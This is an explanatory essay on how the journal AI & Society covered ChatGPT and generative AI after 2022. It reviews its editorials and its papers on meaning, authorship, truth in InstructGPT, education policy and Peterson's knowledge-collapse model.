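# How the journal AI &amp; Society covered ChatGPT and generative AI after 2022

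## What is AI &amp; Society, and how did it take up ChatGPT?

AI &amp; Society is an academic journal on the social, cultural and philosophical side of computing. Springer Nature publishes it under the subtitle "Knowledge, Culture and Communication". Its authors come from philosophy, the social sciences, law, design and the arts, and some are engineers. The journal had been publishing debates about artificial intelligence for about thirty-five years when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent answers to almost any request, in November 2022. It has since published dozens of papers, columns and editorials on ChatGPT and similar systems.

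The journal grew out of a British debate about the purpose of AI research. Karamjit S. Gill, its editor for decades, organised an early conference on "AI for Society" in Brighton, chaired by the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett. Richard Ennals, one of the speakers, became a founding editor. Gill (2025) recalls in *The end AI innocence* that Ennals was working at Imperial College and for the Alvey Directorate, the British government's advanced computing programme, and in 1986 proposed a "Strategic Health Initiative" to apply the new techniques to health care. The name plays on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, and Ennals published the idea in a book with "Star Wars" in its title. The founders also started an AI for Society Club, whose members hoped to use AI to relieve social problems but encountered gaps in understanding between specialists and everyone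 else.

The founding year of AI & Society is uncertain. The journal's current description lists 1986, an earlier page listed 1987, and Gill's editorial includes both. The founders probably agreed on the journal in 1986 and published the first issue in 1987.

In both descriptions, the journal asks every author for an explicit argument about consequences for society and mentions that new technologies may pose existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the current one, it also calls for a "paradigm shift" in how people design and regulate digital systems, invites work on values "beyond algorithmic optimization, efficiency, or profitability", and gives a central place to the tacit, which is what people know without being able to put it into words. The current description is therefore an editorial position as well as a statement of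 scope. It doesn't bar an author who thinks that AI needs more optimisation and fewer misgivings, but that author would be arguing against the journal's stated position.

The earlier page listed Gill as the only editor. More recently, the Queensland University of Technology's *Announcement* reported that Marcus Foth had joined as an associate editor alongside Karamjit S. Gill and Satinder P. Gill. Foth works with Xin Wei Sha on the Curmudgeon Corner, the journal's section for short, opinionated pieces.

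### Papers, forums and curmudgeons

How much readers can rely on a contribution depends a good deal on the section it appeared in. Under the earlier rules, main papers ran to about 10,000 words and Open Forum papers, which could include strategic ideas and critical reviews, to about 8,000. Both were peer reviewed, as were the long multi-author papers of a Network section. The Student Forum offered emerging researchers 6,000 words, a mentor from the advisory board and formal review. The editorial board itself reviewed Curmudgeon columns, which ran to about 1,000 words.

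The journal's current rules no longer list the Student Forum, and they give review articles their own section. The journal treats a Curmudgeon piece as a letter to the editor of up to 1,500 words, with at most two authors and three references, and welcomes "a slightly combative or contrarian edge". The reference limit leaves writers little room to document their positions. The rules also strongly discourage authors from using language models for anything but grammar and translation. The editors write editorials to introduce an issue and to say what is on their minds. A citation to the journal does not show which kind of piece it refers to, so a two-page column and a fifteen-page refereed article can look alike in a reference list.

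### How a language model writes

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. A neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable values, takes in the tokens so far and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next in an existing text, and adjusts the values to make that token slightly more probable. It does this an enormous number of times. To write, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability falls on "Paris", but after "My favourite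 city is", many tokens share it, which is why the same request can produce different answers. Further training, which relies partly on people's judgements of sample answers, teaches the model to respond to questions instead of just continuing the text. No step in the basic loop checks whether a sentence is true, so a model can produce a hallucination, a fluent but false statement. Newer systems can search the web or work through long drafts before they answer, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Generative AI is the wider term for systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request.

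### The size of the coverage, and the delay

Article titles listed in the computer-science bibliography dblp give a rough measure of how much *AI &amp; Society* published on the subject. No title in Volume 38, which covers 2023, contains "ChatGPT", "GPT", "language model", "LLM", "generative AI" or "generative artificial intelligence". Volume 39 has ten titles with at least one of these terms, the first in August 2024, and Volume 40 has 38 in the first five issues of 2025.

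| Volume | Titles listed (approximate) | Titles with a search word | Of these, three pages or shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 (2023) | 246 | 0 | 0 |
| 39 (2024) | 304 | 10 | 7 |
| 40 (2025), numbers 1 to 5 | 363 | 38 | 14 |

The last column uses page length as a rough guide to the type of item, because dblp does not record which section an item belongs to. A Curmudgeon column is about three pages long, and by that measure most of what the journal printed under these words in 2024 was opinion. In 2025, most of the items were longer papers.

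Searching by title misses some relevant papers. "Is LaMDA sentient?", a short piece by Max Griffiths in the April 2024 issue, is about a Google language model, but its title contains none of the search words. Neither does "AI chatbots and liberal education" or "Pauses, parrots, and poor arguments", a column on calls for AI regulation. The search also overcounts slightly, because some of the papers with "generative AI" in their titles are about pictures. The listing for volume 40 stops at page 4167 of number 5, in June 2025, but the volume continued. Stapleton (2025), *AI, society, and the shadows of our desires*, begins on page 5109 of number 7, in October. The figure of 38 is therefore a minimum for the year.

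The zero for 2023 needs the most care in interpretation, because it comes mainly from the delay before accepted papers appear in a numbered issue. For example, the philosophers of technology Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel wrote a main paper on the contrast between appearance and reality that both admirers and critics of ChatGPT take for granted. According to the first page of Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), *ChatGPT*, the journal received the manuscript on 11 March 2023, less than four months after the chatbot's release, and accepted it on 5 June. The paper appeared in a numbered issue in October 2024, sixteen months after acceptance. Readers could see it sooner, because Springer publishes accepted papers on its website before assigning them to an issue. The editors also respond quickly, with a median of nine days from submission to first decision, according to the earlier journal page.

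The acceptance date, or failing that the date of online publication, is a better guide than the issue date to what an author could have known. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel discuss GPT-4, which OpenAI released three days after the journal received their manuscript, so they must have updated the text in revision. They could not have updated it for anything after June 2023. A reader who goes by the issue date will credit them with another sixteen months of experience with the technology, and may wonder why they leave so much of it out. The LaMDA column is a similar case. It responds to events from the summer of 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine took the model's statements about itself as signs of sentience.

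### Gill's editorials

Editorials do not wait in this queue, so the first printed responses to ChatGPT came from the editor. Gill (2023), *Seeing beyond the lens of Platonic Embodiment*, went online on 20 June 2023 and opened the August issue. Gill asks why, if AI promises so much for farming, medicine and education, there is now "a cultural crisis of embedding AI in societies". Gill considers a lack of global regulation and the weakness of existing ethics as causes, and then the culture of the technology industry. On the last, Gill quotes John Naughton, a British newspaper columnist on technology, who says that people in the industry build what they believe may threaten humanity while they ask governments to regulate it. Gill clearly favours the cultural explanation, and presents generative AI as a Faustian bargain in which people trade the human soul to the devil for services that delight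 them.

Gill's editorial describes a mood vividly, but its argument has a gap. Gill blames social media for the concrete damage the editorial mentions, to democratic debate and to teenagers' mental health. Whether chatbots would do the same kind of harm was an open question in June 2023, and Gill more or less assumes they would.

The other figure in that editorial is Joseph Weizenbaum, and Gill later wrote two more editorials centred on him. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the program ELIZA in 1966. It picked out key words in a typed sentence and returned them, often as a question, as a psychotherapist might. Some users believed it understood them. This disturbed Weizenbaum, who later wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) against the belief that calculation can replace human judgement. "Eliza! A reckoning with Cartesian magic"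 opened the February 2024 issue, and Gill (2024), in *Eliza and the artist*, followed in April. "Cartesian" refers to Descartes's division of mind from body. In the second editorial, Gill contrasts this division with the experience of artists, who hold that ChatGPT disregards the human spirit and the ties between people, and so undermines the creative process. One of them is the songwriter Nick Cave, who thinks that a real song comes out of suffering and that ChatGPT has endured nothing.

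*The Limits of Computation*, an essay from outside the journal, goes back to ELIZA as Gill did. It recommends looking at such precursors to understand ChatGPT, and returns to Weizenbaum's view that human thought does not reduce to logical functions. The comparison fits the users, who are still quick to see a mind behind fluent sentences, better than it fits the machines. Weizenbaum thought the illusion would end once somebody explained the program. That was reasonable with ELIZA, since a programmer could read its script and see where each reply came from. The developers of a language model can explain the procedure, as above, but they cannot read the model in this way to find out why it produced a particular word. Explanation is therefore at best a partial remedy for the illusion, and the question of what goes on inside the system is harder to dismiss than it was in 1966.

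Gill's editorial of February 2025, "The end AI innocence: genie is out of the bottle", is a tribute to Ennals. It opens with a reference to "this age of ChatGPTs and LLMs" and then turns to Ennals's earlier writing. Ennals held that the time of powerful ideas in AI was long past and that the mood had changed "from exploration to exploitation" as the technology left the laboratory, companies sold it to billions of people, and the difficult questions about responsibility were left to others. Ennals also looked back at the knowledge engineers of the 1980s, who interviewed human experts and tried to turn their knowledge into rules for a computer, which worked well for explicit knowledge but badly for tacit knowledge.

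Ennals published the remark about powerful ideas in 2016. The following year, researchers at Google described the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and its competitors, so the editorial repeats a judgement that was already out of date. Its point about tacit knowledge holds up better, but does not apply directly to language models. The knowledge engineers failed because experts could not state their own rules. A language model does not need stated rules, since it picks up regularities from what people have written, including many that no writer could have formulated. One can still argue that text leaves out what nurses and carpenters learn by touch and sight, but that is a different argument, which the editorial does not make. Its section on responsibility applies to language models unchanged, because it concerns the companies and professions that use the technology, whatever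 that technology is.

Generative AI was still only one of the journal's subjects. Gill comments on nine contributions to that issue, and only two are about generative AI. One is a warning to businesses that draws on the California Gold Rush. The other is a column by Quan-Hoang Vuong and Manh-Tung Ho on whether language models will give people more words and less understanding, especially those who speak "weaker" languages. The other seven contributions cover topics the journal had been discussing for years, such as fairness in prediction, personal identity and embodiment.

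### What "humanistic" means in practice

According to its contents pages, AI &amp; Society devoted most of one 2023 issue to urban AI and much of another to hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and postphenomenology, which studies how tools shape their users' experience. The February 2024 issue had groups of papers on art and colonialism and on the legal imagination. Two papers in these volumes interpret Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. The most common methods are conceptual analysis, close reading of texts, images and policy documents, and, in empirical papers, interviews and questionnaires. Recent papers include a survey of 216 Australian ChatGPT users about health care and a survey of 221 trainee teachers in Turkey about anxiety over AI.

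Direct tests of language models are much rarer. Going by titles alone, roughly half a dozen of the 48 items in the table examine what a particular system produced. One assesses GPT-4's command of English as people speak it outside the richer English-speaking countries, and another looks at the advice ChatGPT gives on coming out. No new model, benchmark or training method appears in any title. Working without such tests suits questions such as what it takes to be an author, where a better definition is itself a result, but it is poorly suited to claims about what these systems cannot do. A writer who has not measured a limit cannot tell whether it applies to language models in general or only to the version available at the time.

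## Do language models mean what they write, and who is the author?

Some of the journal's claims about language models are factual, and a test could refute them, while others concern what words such as "meaning" and "author" should cover. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel write almost entirely about the second kind. They argue that the people who debated ChatGPT in early 2023 disagreed about the machine but shared an old and doubtful view of language.

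### Three positions and three shared assumptions

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel call the positions on language models "the good, the bad, and the uninteresting". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, found ChatGPT uninteresting because its techniques were not new, although the public thought it revolutionary. Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender thought it bad because a program with no access to the things words refer to can still write as if it knew about them, and so mislead people. Others took fluent writing as a sign of real mental ability. Lemoine believed LaMDA's statements about its own sentience, and a group at Microsoft saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

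According to the paper, all three camps treat technology as separate from people, either as a neutral tool or as an agent that does good or harm by itself. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think people and tools shape each other. Someone who drafts with ChatGPT thinks less about sentences and more about prompts, which probably changes what writing feels like. The camps also assume that speakers fully control their language, although everyone inherits a vocabulary that influences what they can easily think.

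The paper's main target is the third assumption, the division between appearance and reality, which Coeckelbergh and Gunkel trace to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who take shadows on a wall for real things. Its best-known modern form is the Chinese room, a thought experiment published by the philosopher John Searle in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass back correct answers without understanding any of it. Searle concluded that simulating understanding is different from having it. LeCun and Bender reason this way about ChatGPT, while Lemoine accepts the same division but reaches the opposite conclusion about what lies behind the appearance. All three expect that once we know what the machine really is, we will know how to treat it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel propose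 two ways to drop the division altogether.

### Text as a joint performance

The first way comes from Coeckelbergh's earlier work on digital deception, which compares it to stage magic. The usual remedy for deception is to have the chatbot announce that it is a machine, as a magician might admit to a trick. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel grant that this looks sensible but object that it keeps the contrast between the trick and the truth. They would rather describe the whole process that produces a text. In a letter of condolence written with ChatGPT, for example, the user provides the dead man's name and a memory of him. The conventions of such letters come from the training texts, the gentle tone from the company's training, and the phrase "sorry for your loss" from the English language. People, language and machine are then co-authors, and none of them is in full control.

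This is hard to fault as a description of how the letter came about, but it works less well for errors. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would call the output "simply text" and avoid the word "hallucination". But if ChatGPT cites an article that nobody wrote, the reader needs to know that the reference only looks real. This ordinary distinction between appearance and reality doesn't depend on Plato's philosophy.

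### From the author to the reader

The second way goes further and draws on four thinkers from linguistics and French literary theory. Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss founder of structural linguistics, held that a word gets its meaning from how it differs from other words. "Warm" means what it does partly because English also has "hot" and "tepid". A dictionary works similarly, since it defines words only with other words.

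Jacques Derrida used this idea against logocentrism, his term for trusting speech over writing because a speaker is present to vouch for it. Plato complained in the *Phaedrus* that writing seems intelligent but knows nothing of what it says. Derrida replied that speech depends on the same system of differences, so it has no privileged access to the truth either. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel see the complaint that ChatGPT does not know what it is writing about as a repeat of Plato's.

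In "Death of the Author", Roland Barthes argued that the reader, rather than the author, makes a text's meaning. He described a text as a mixture of earlier writings that becomes a whole only when someone reads it. Michel Foucault treated the author as a social role with a history. He argued that modern societies began to insist on authors when they wanted to hold someone responsible for what a text said, and that a later society might do without the role.

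Together, these ideas explain how a program that has learned only from text can write passages that make sense, a result that puzzled many people. If words get their meaning from their relations to other words, then a system that calculates those relations in enormous detail has what it needs. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel say that it needs nothing outside the texts, with the important qualification that the texts make sense *to humans*.

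A blog post, *ChatGPT Can't Write*, disputes the argument using the same three French writers, Barthes, Foucault and Derrida. The blogger imagines three bags of paper slips, with names in the first, phrases such as "wants to be a" in the second and professions in the third. Drawing one slip from each always produces a sentence that makes sense, but nobody would say that the bags can write. The blogger doubts that any of the three writers would have called ChatGPT's output writing either. Gunkel replied in the comments that this depends on the definition of "write", and that a language model does produce the pattern of differences that Derrida had in mind. The blogger asked whether a photocopier produces it too. Gunkel said yes, because otherwise one could not tell the copy from the original.

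I count that exchange against the paper, because a property that photocopiers share cannot be what makes ChatGPT a challenge to Western philosophy. But the bags are not a fair model of ChatGPT, because they produce only one kind of sentence and cannot respond to a question. Another commenter pointed out that the blogger described only ChatGPT's last step, choosing a word, and left out the calculations before it, which researchers understand poorly.

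### The charge of relativism

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel answer the objection that anything goes if no author and no outside reality guarantees what a text means. They reply that such absolute foundations never existed. They quote the rhetorician Robert Scott, for whom relativism describes a society that has to set its standards cooperatively and keep renewing them, and they point to a pluralism in which cultures share norms but apply them differently. They also quote Derrida's protest that he never denied that things exist outside texts, only that we can reach them without interpretation.

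This answer is good for values and for interpreting poems, but weaker for the dose of a medicine. If a community agrees on a standard dose that is too high, it will still make patients ill, even if the community renews the agreement every year. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel accept that there are things in the world, but they do not explain how those things correct a mistaken agreement.

They also expect the complaint that their view is impractical, and reply that it frees people to ask about power: who decides what a chatbot may write, whose labour it depends on, and whom it leaves out. Those are the right questions, but one can ask them without giving up the distinction between appearance and reality. People who expose bad working conditions behind a polished product usually rely on that distinction.

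### What might be missing

The journal accepted another main paper three days before Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's, and it draws nearly the opposite lesson from ChatGPT. Soeffner (2023), in *Meaning–thinking–AI*, starts from Alan Turing's test of 1950, which a machine passes if its answers are indistinguishable from a person's. The test deliberately ignores what thinking is like for the one who thinks. Soeffner turns it round and uses machines to test theories of thinking:

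1. According to some theory, anything that can do a certain task thinks.
2. A machine now does that task.
3. The machine does not think, because it experiences nothing.
4. So the theory is wrong, or at best describes one ingredient of thinking.

Saussure's structuralism is among the first theories to fail. Computers combine signs according to their relations, but in Soeffner's view they find nothing meaningful by doing so. The theory that thinking consists of forming mental representations also fails, since image generators produce representations. Descartes's appeal to self-reflection fails too, because programs monitor their own operations.

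The remaining view is that meaning is something felt. Soeffner uses the German word *Sinn*, which covers meaning, the five senses, a feel for a skill, desire, direction and purpose. In this account, thinking means shaping and articulating all of these. Babies babble with melody and emotion before their sounds have any content, so a child who learns words is fitting them to a life that already matters to the child. A language model has words but no such life, so it is false to say that it "knows" or "decides". Flatly denying that it does is also misleading, because it gets the results that knowing and deciding would get. Soeffner calls this state "not not thinking".

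The weak point is the third step. A follower of Saussure could accept the first two and conclude that the machine does think, or at least means something. To rule that out, Soeffner must already know that the machine experiences nothing, and the reversed test cannot show this because it assumes it. Soeffner also contrasts a child's years of practice with a computer that receives a whole grammar and dictionary in seconds, which describes older software. A language model learns from examples too, although without a body or a mother.

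Still, the two papers disagree less than they seem to. A widow may find comfort in a machine-written condolence letter even though nothing in the machine felt sorry. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can explain why the letter makes sense to her, and Soeffner describes what was missing when it was written. They disagree about which of these to call meaning. I think ordinary usage covers both, since we ask what a sentence means and also whether the speaker meant it.

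Browning (2024), in *Personhood and AI*, also finds something missing in language models. The subtitle, "Why large language models don't understand us", links the failure to personhood and presents it as a failure to understand people rather than sentences. Outside the journal, Agüera y Arcas (2022) had argued the opposite in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, that statistics do amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". If understanding is something an observation could disprove, a model that keeps passing the tests has a strong claim to it, but no number of passed tests will be enough if understanding requires Soeffner's felt sense.

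Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes three necessary conditions for personhood: agency, self-awareness and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe and want. Ward looked for evidence of each in the machine-learning literature and found it "surprisingly inconclusive". This conclusion is more cautious than Browning's subtitle, though it concerns systems up to early 2025.

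### How truth gets into a model

Most of the papers so far treat the model as a finished product. In *Truth machines*, an Open Forum paper accepted in August 2023, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) examine how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a 2022 model closely related to ChatGPT. They find that OpenAI layered several philosophical theories of truth into the model.

Training on internet text favours the consensus theory of truth, which holds that the truth is what everyone agrees on, because a frequent statement becomes a probable one. When asked the colour of a plane's black box, InstructGPT answered black, though it is usually orange. Predicting the next word also favours the coherence theory, which holds that a true statement fits with others. Given the premises that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, InstructGPT gave "mortal" a probability of 99.12%.

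OpenAI then hired 40 people to compare sample answers and pick the best. These labelers knew that objects fall downward and unicorns do not exist, so their choices introduced the correspondence theory of truth, which holds that a true statement matches the world. But OpenAI also told them to prefer helpful answers, which is closer to pragmatism, the theory that judges a statement by its usefulness. This preference for usefulness showed in the model's answer to a silly question about what bears wear when they fight in the wild. The answer was that they usually use claws and teeth but may wear protective gear at a staged event. By January 2023, ChatGPT answered the questions about the black box and the bears correctly.

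The paper's best experiment gave the phrase "Two plus two equals" to GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of every available size, 100 times each, and allowed one word in reply. The larger models were wrong more often, in some cases about a quarter of the time. The wrong answer was typically "five", from George Orwell's *1984*, where the Party can make people believe that two and two make five. Sums such as "three plus three" produced much less variation, which supports the literary explanation over poor arithmetic. Training on human preferences removed the error in all but one model. This training made the models better at sums but less faithful to the texts they learned from, and someone at OpenAI had to decide which of the two mattered.

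Human judgement can add mistakes as well as remove them, and the paper contains an unintended example. In an appendix, Munn and colleagues consider the statement that 70% of the people who caught a disease were vaccinated. InstructGPT's answer was that this showed the vaccine was effective, and they reply that a person with some general knowledge could infer that it was ineffective. Neither conclusion follows without knowing how many people were vaccinated. Suppose that 950 people in a town of 1,000 are vaccinated, and 100 fall ill, 70 of them vaccinated. Then about 7% of the vaccinated caught the disease, compared with 60% of the unvaccinated, so the vaccine is very effective. A labeler who made the same inference as Munn and colleagues would have trained the error into the model.

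### What performance can settle

Munn and colleagues also write that language models match patterns but cannot develop broader theories. When GPT-4 gave them a tidy proof that 2 + 2 = 4, they doubted that it had carried out the steps and suggested that it might be repeating its training data with some clever filling-in. They imagined a demon producing an equally convincing proof that 2 + 2 = 5. When they asked GPT-4 to play the demon, it declined and instead defined a new operation that adds two equal numbers and then one more, so that two and two give five. A mathematician could reasonably have given the same answer, which somewhat weakens the example.

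In 2023 it was fair to suspect that a model proving 2 + 2 = 4 was repeating a textbook, since many textbooks contain such proofs. A new result is a better test. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another such map. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and was highly unlikely to turn up by brute force. The model could not have copied it, because no counterexample was known before. The claim that these systems can only repeat and rearrange is therefore false.

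This does not affect Soeffner's position. Soeffner accepted from the start that machines would equal and then overtake people at one intellectual task after another, and places thinking in experience, which a counterexample does not display. No future result can therefore count against the position or in its favour. Evidence about experience would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a theory of which physical processes give rise to it, but there is no agreed theory of that kind.

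### Who answers for the text?

Any competent algebraist can check the counterexample, so it doesn't need an author to vouch for it. Readers can't check most texts this way. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to take the wrong dose of a medicine and he becomes ill. He asked because he didn't know the right dose, so he couldn't check the answer, and now he wants to know who is responsible.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's first route leaves too many candidates for author. The man who typed the question, the company, its developers, the machine and the English language are all co-authors. The machine and the language cannot apologise or pay, and the paper gives no rule for dividing the blame among the others. On the second route there is no author, and Coeckelbergh and Gunkel openly call the results "unauthorized". But if Foucault was right that societies invented authors in order to have someone to punish,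 they will still need someone to punish when there is no author. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel say that responsibility means responding to others, and that developers should build systems that respond to people's needs. This advice is for developers and does not identify anyone the sick man could sue.

Separating responsibility from authorship probably solves this problem. A carmaker is responsible for faulty brakes even though it isn't the author of anything. Responsibility doesn't require an inner life either, since, as Ward notes, the law can already treat companies as persons. Both approaches could accept this, but then the theory of the author is less useful for the ethics of chatbots than the paper suggests.

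In *Authorship and ChatGPT*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) defend a stricter idea of authorship. They argue that ChatGPT is not an author because it cannot assert or promise anything and has no beliefs or intentions. To promise is to take on a commitment, which a program does not do by writing "I promise". Users who rely on a model's answer, such as "The capital of France is Paris", will treat it as a statement regardless of this debate. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether the model has said something if it has no mind.

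Munn and colleagues offer a compromise in which everything the machine says is also a speech act by a scattered network of people. They too use Foucault, but they draw on his late lectures on *parrhesia*, the Greek term for frank speech by someone who takes a risk in telling the truth. A chatbot takes no such risk, and its owner can collect the revenue while using a disclaimer to pass the risk to the user. These lectures are more useful to the sick man than Foucault's earlier prediction of the end of the author, because they direct attention to who gains from the speech and who bears the risk.

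Gunkel has tried co-authoring a paper with ChatGPT. According to *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel “Co-Authored” with ChatGPT*, a post on the same blog, a note on how the paper was written refers to "the Authors", but the paper carries only Gunkel's name. The journal that published it, *Human-Machine Communication*, does not allow AI in a byline, on the grounds that machines cannot accept responsibility.

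Ordinary readers seem to hold a view somewhere between these theories. In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024) surveyed 602 people about a writer who had low, medium or high levels of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. The amount of help affected how far participants saw the writer as the novel's author and creator and as responsible for it, but whether the helper was a person or an AI did not. However, participants thought it more important to disclose human help than AI help, and they attributed more authorship and responsibility to a human helper than to an AI that had done the same work.

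These are opinions about a harmless novel, so they cannot show who should be liable for a wrong dose. They do suggest that people think of authorship as a matter of degree, which fits the first route better than the second. They also suggest a gap in responsibility. If more help makes the writer less responsible, as seems likely, a machine's help does so as much as a human assistant's, but the machine is seen as less responsible than the human would be.

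## What did the journal's authors expect for teaching, research and work?

Chatbots made authorship a practical problem for teachers because a university has to give each mark to one named student. Chan (2023), in *AI chatbots and liberal education*, took up the subject in August 2023 from the perspective of liberal education, which aims more to develop a person's judgement than to prepare them for a particular job. Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama use the subtitle of *Fight fire with fire*, a two-page piece that dblp lists in the March 2025 issue, to ask why not be more tolerant of ChatGPT in academic writing.

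### Writing to learn and writing to report

An objection to chatbot-written essays from liberal education depends on the premise that students learn by writing. A student comes to understand a subject by finding an argument and repairing its gaps, and a chatbot that writes the essay removes that exercise, however good the result. The objection also depends on students not getting the same exercise in another way, such as by taking apart a draft the chatbot wrote.

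The case for tolerating AI help with writing is strongest when a researcher has already done the work and only has to report it. *Friend or Foe?* (Fecher, Hebing and colleagues, 2023), a review of early opinion, quotes a commentator who calls scholarly writing "a means to an end". If that is right, help with the prose does science no harm, and researchers who write in a second language benefit most. A strict ban would also hurt them most. The review cites a test in which several AI-text detectors consistently mistook non-native speakers' writing for a machine's.

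Both arguments can be right, because a student essay on *Hamlet* is useful only to the student who writes it, while other researchers need research papers. Cases in between are harder, such as a doctoral thesis, which is supposed to train its author and inform its readers.

In *Bullshit universities*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue against replacing teachers with AI. They think anyone who understands what kind of output these systems produce will see that doing so would be "profoundly misguided", and they also cite the history of automation in other settings.

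Later evidence gives some support to the worry that people who use AI get less mental practice. Acemoglu et al (2026) cite several studies in which AI reduced the effort people put into learning. In one experiment, people who wrote with ChatGPT were worse at remembering their own arguments, though this doesn't show that they would learn less over a whole course.

### Rules for authors and students

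Publishers settled the question of authorship quickly. According to *ChatGPT applications in academic writing*, Springer Nature, SAGE, Taylor & Francis, Wiley and others placed restrictions on ChatGPT because they considered it inconsistent with their standards for authors, and *Science* banned its use. British universities were much less uniform. *Global insights* gives these early figures:

| Position on ChatGPT | Share of UK universities |
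|---|---|
| No proper policy or guidelines | 61% |
| Allowed with citation, unless the teacher objects | 12% |
| Each teacher decides | 10% |
| Banned unless the teacher permits it | 9% |
| Banned completely | 8% |

Gulumbe, Audu and Hashim examined both groups in *Balancing AI and academic integrity*, published in the same issue as Wang and Yokoyama's piece. They found positions ranging from strict regulation to strategies for using the technology. They see the guidelines as part of a broader attempt to adopt AI while keeping ethical standards, not merely as a reaction to ChatGPT.

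Publishers can enforce a rule about who may be an author much more easily than a rule about AI use, because the authors' names are on the first page. An editor who can't trust AI detectors has to rely on what authors disclose, which may leave an honest author worse off than one who keeps quiet. *Authorship, Integrity, and AI*, a paper for a conference in April 2026, reports that many leading education journals had no explicit guidance on AI.

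### What researchers expected for research

Fecher and colleagues, most of them at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, wanted to know what would happen to research. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer open questions and then rank the whole group's answers. In the first round, 72 specialists in research and AI listed possible uses, limits and risks. The team sorted these into categories and sent the same people a second questionnaire, which 52 answered less than half a year after ChatGPT's release.

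The experts expected language models to reduce drudgery more than to produce discoveries. They ranked improving text as the most important use, followed by summarising it and writing code, and 86.5% thought the models valuable for administrative tasks. They chose incorrectness, especially in references, as the main limitation. They considered bias towards dominant opinions the greatest risk, followed by disinformation and then a flood of semi-automated papers that would overwhelm peer review. Three quarters agreed that the models would promote disinformation. Even so, most thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 82.7% rejected the idea that language models could replace researchers.

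Fecher and colleagues admit that their sample may have leaned towards people comfortable with technology. About 60% of the respondents already used language models in their work or planned to, so their optimism about the overall benefits is not surprising. Their fears are more informative, because the sample was probably biased towards optimism.

### The knowledge collapse model

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson 2024), which the journal published in January 2025, presents a mathematical model of the Delphi experts' greatest fear, that language models favour mainstream opinion. It defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and worth having. By this definition, the knowledge in an archive that nobody visits has collapsed, even if every document survives.

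Other researchers had already studied model collapse, in which AI systems trained on AI output gradually lose the rarer features of the original data. Peterson adds people, who can choose where they get their information and might therefore prevent the loss. The model works as follows:

1. The truth about a subject is a bell-shaped curve. Common views lie in the middle and rare ones in the tails.
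2. In each round, 25 people choose between three options. They can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample, or do nothing. The full price stands for reading the book, and the discount for reading a chatbot's summary.
3. AI samples come only from the middle. In the default version, the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is over 40% of a curve of this shape.
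4. Public knowledge is a second curve, estimated from the latest 100 samples whatever their origin.
5. People earn more the further their sample moves the public curve towards the truth. They see what both kinds of sample earned in earlier rounds and adjust their expectations.
6. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives, takes the public curve for the full range of knowledge, and searches only within it.

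Easily obtained answers do harm here because each person weighs only the benefits and drawbacks to themselves. Someone who saves an afternoon by reading a summary doesn't bear the harm of leaving everyone else with a slightly narrower picture. But rare knowledge becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer, and people who notice this will go back to the full sources, which counteracts the narrowing.

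Suppose 100 letters survive about a textile mill's failure. The writers of 80 blame cheap imports, and the writers of the other 20 blame a flood. A historian who picks letters at random reports the flood 20% of the time, while a chatbot always answers "imports". If half the historians ask the chatbot, the flood makes up only 10% of what the public hears. The next generation of historians takes 10% as the real share and looks for evidence in that proportion. If half of them also use the chatbot, the flood falls to 5%.

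Peterson measures the damage with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For a list of possible answers with true shares p and public shares q, it is

H = √(½ Σ(√p − √q)²)

In the mill example, the distance is 0 when everyone reads the letters, about 0.10 in the first generation with the chatbot and about 0.17 in the second. No one has lied, and imports were probably the main cause.

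In Peterson's simulation, the distance between public beliefs and the truth after nine generations is 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as samples from the full distribution. It rises to 0.22 when AI samples are 20% cheaper and to 0.40 when they are half price. Peterson's headline result is that the 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. For the half-price case, the preprint gives a ratio of 3.2, but its distances imply about 4.4.

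These numbers depend heavily on the settings. If the AI covers everything within two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. If people learn quickly what full samples are worth, they compensate for a fairly large discount. The word "collapse" is justified mainly by the arrival of new generations, because without them the public loses some of the tails and then the loss levels off. Peterson also says explicitly that the curve is a metaphor. Every rare view in it is part of the truth by construction, but in real life the tails contain quack cures as well as neglected philosophers, and losing the quack cures may be good for the public.

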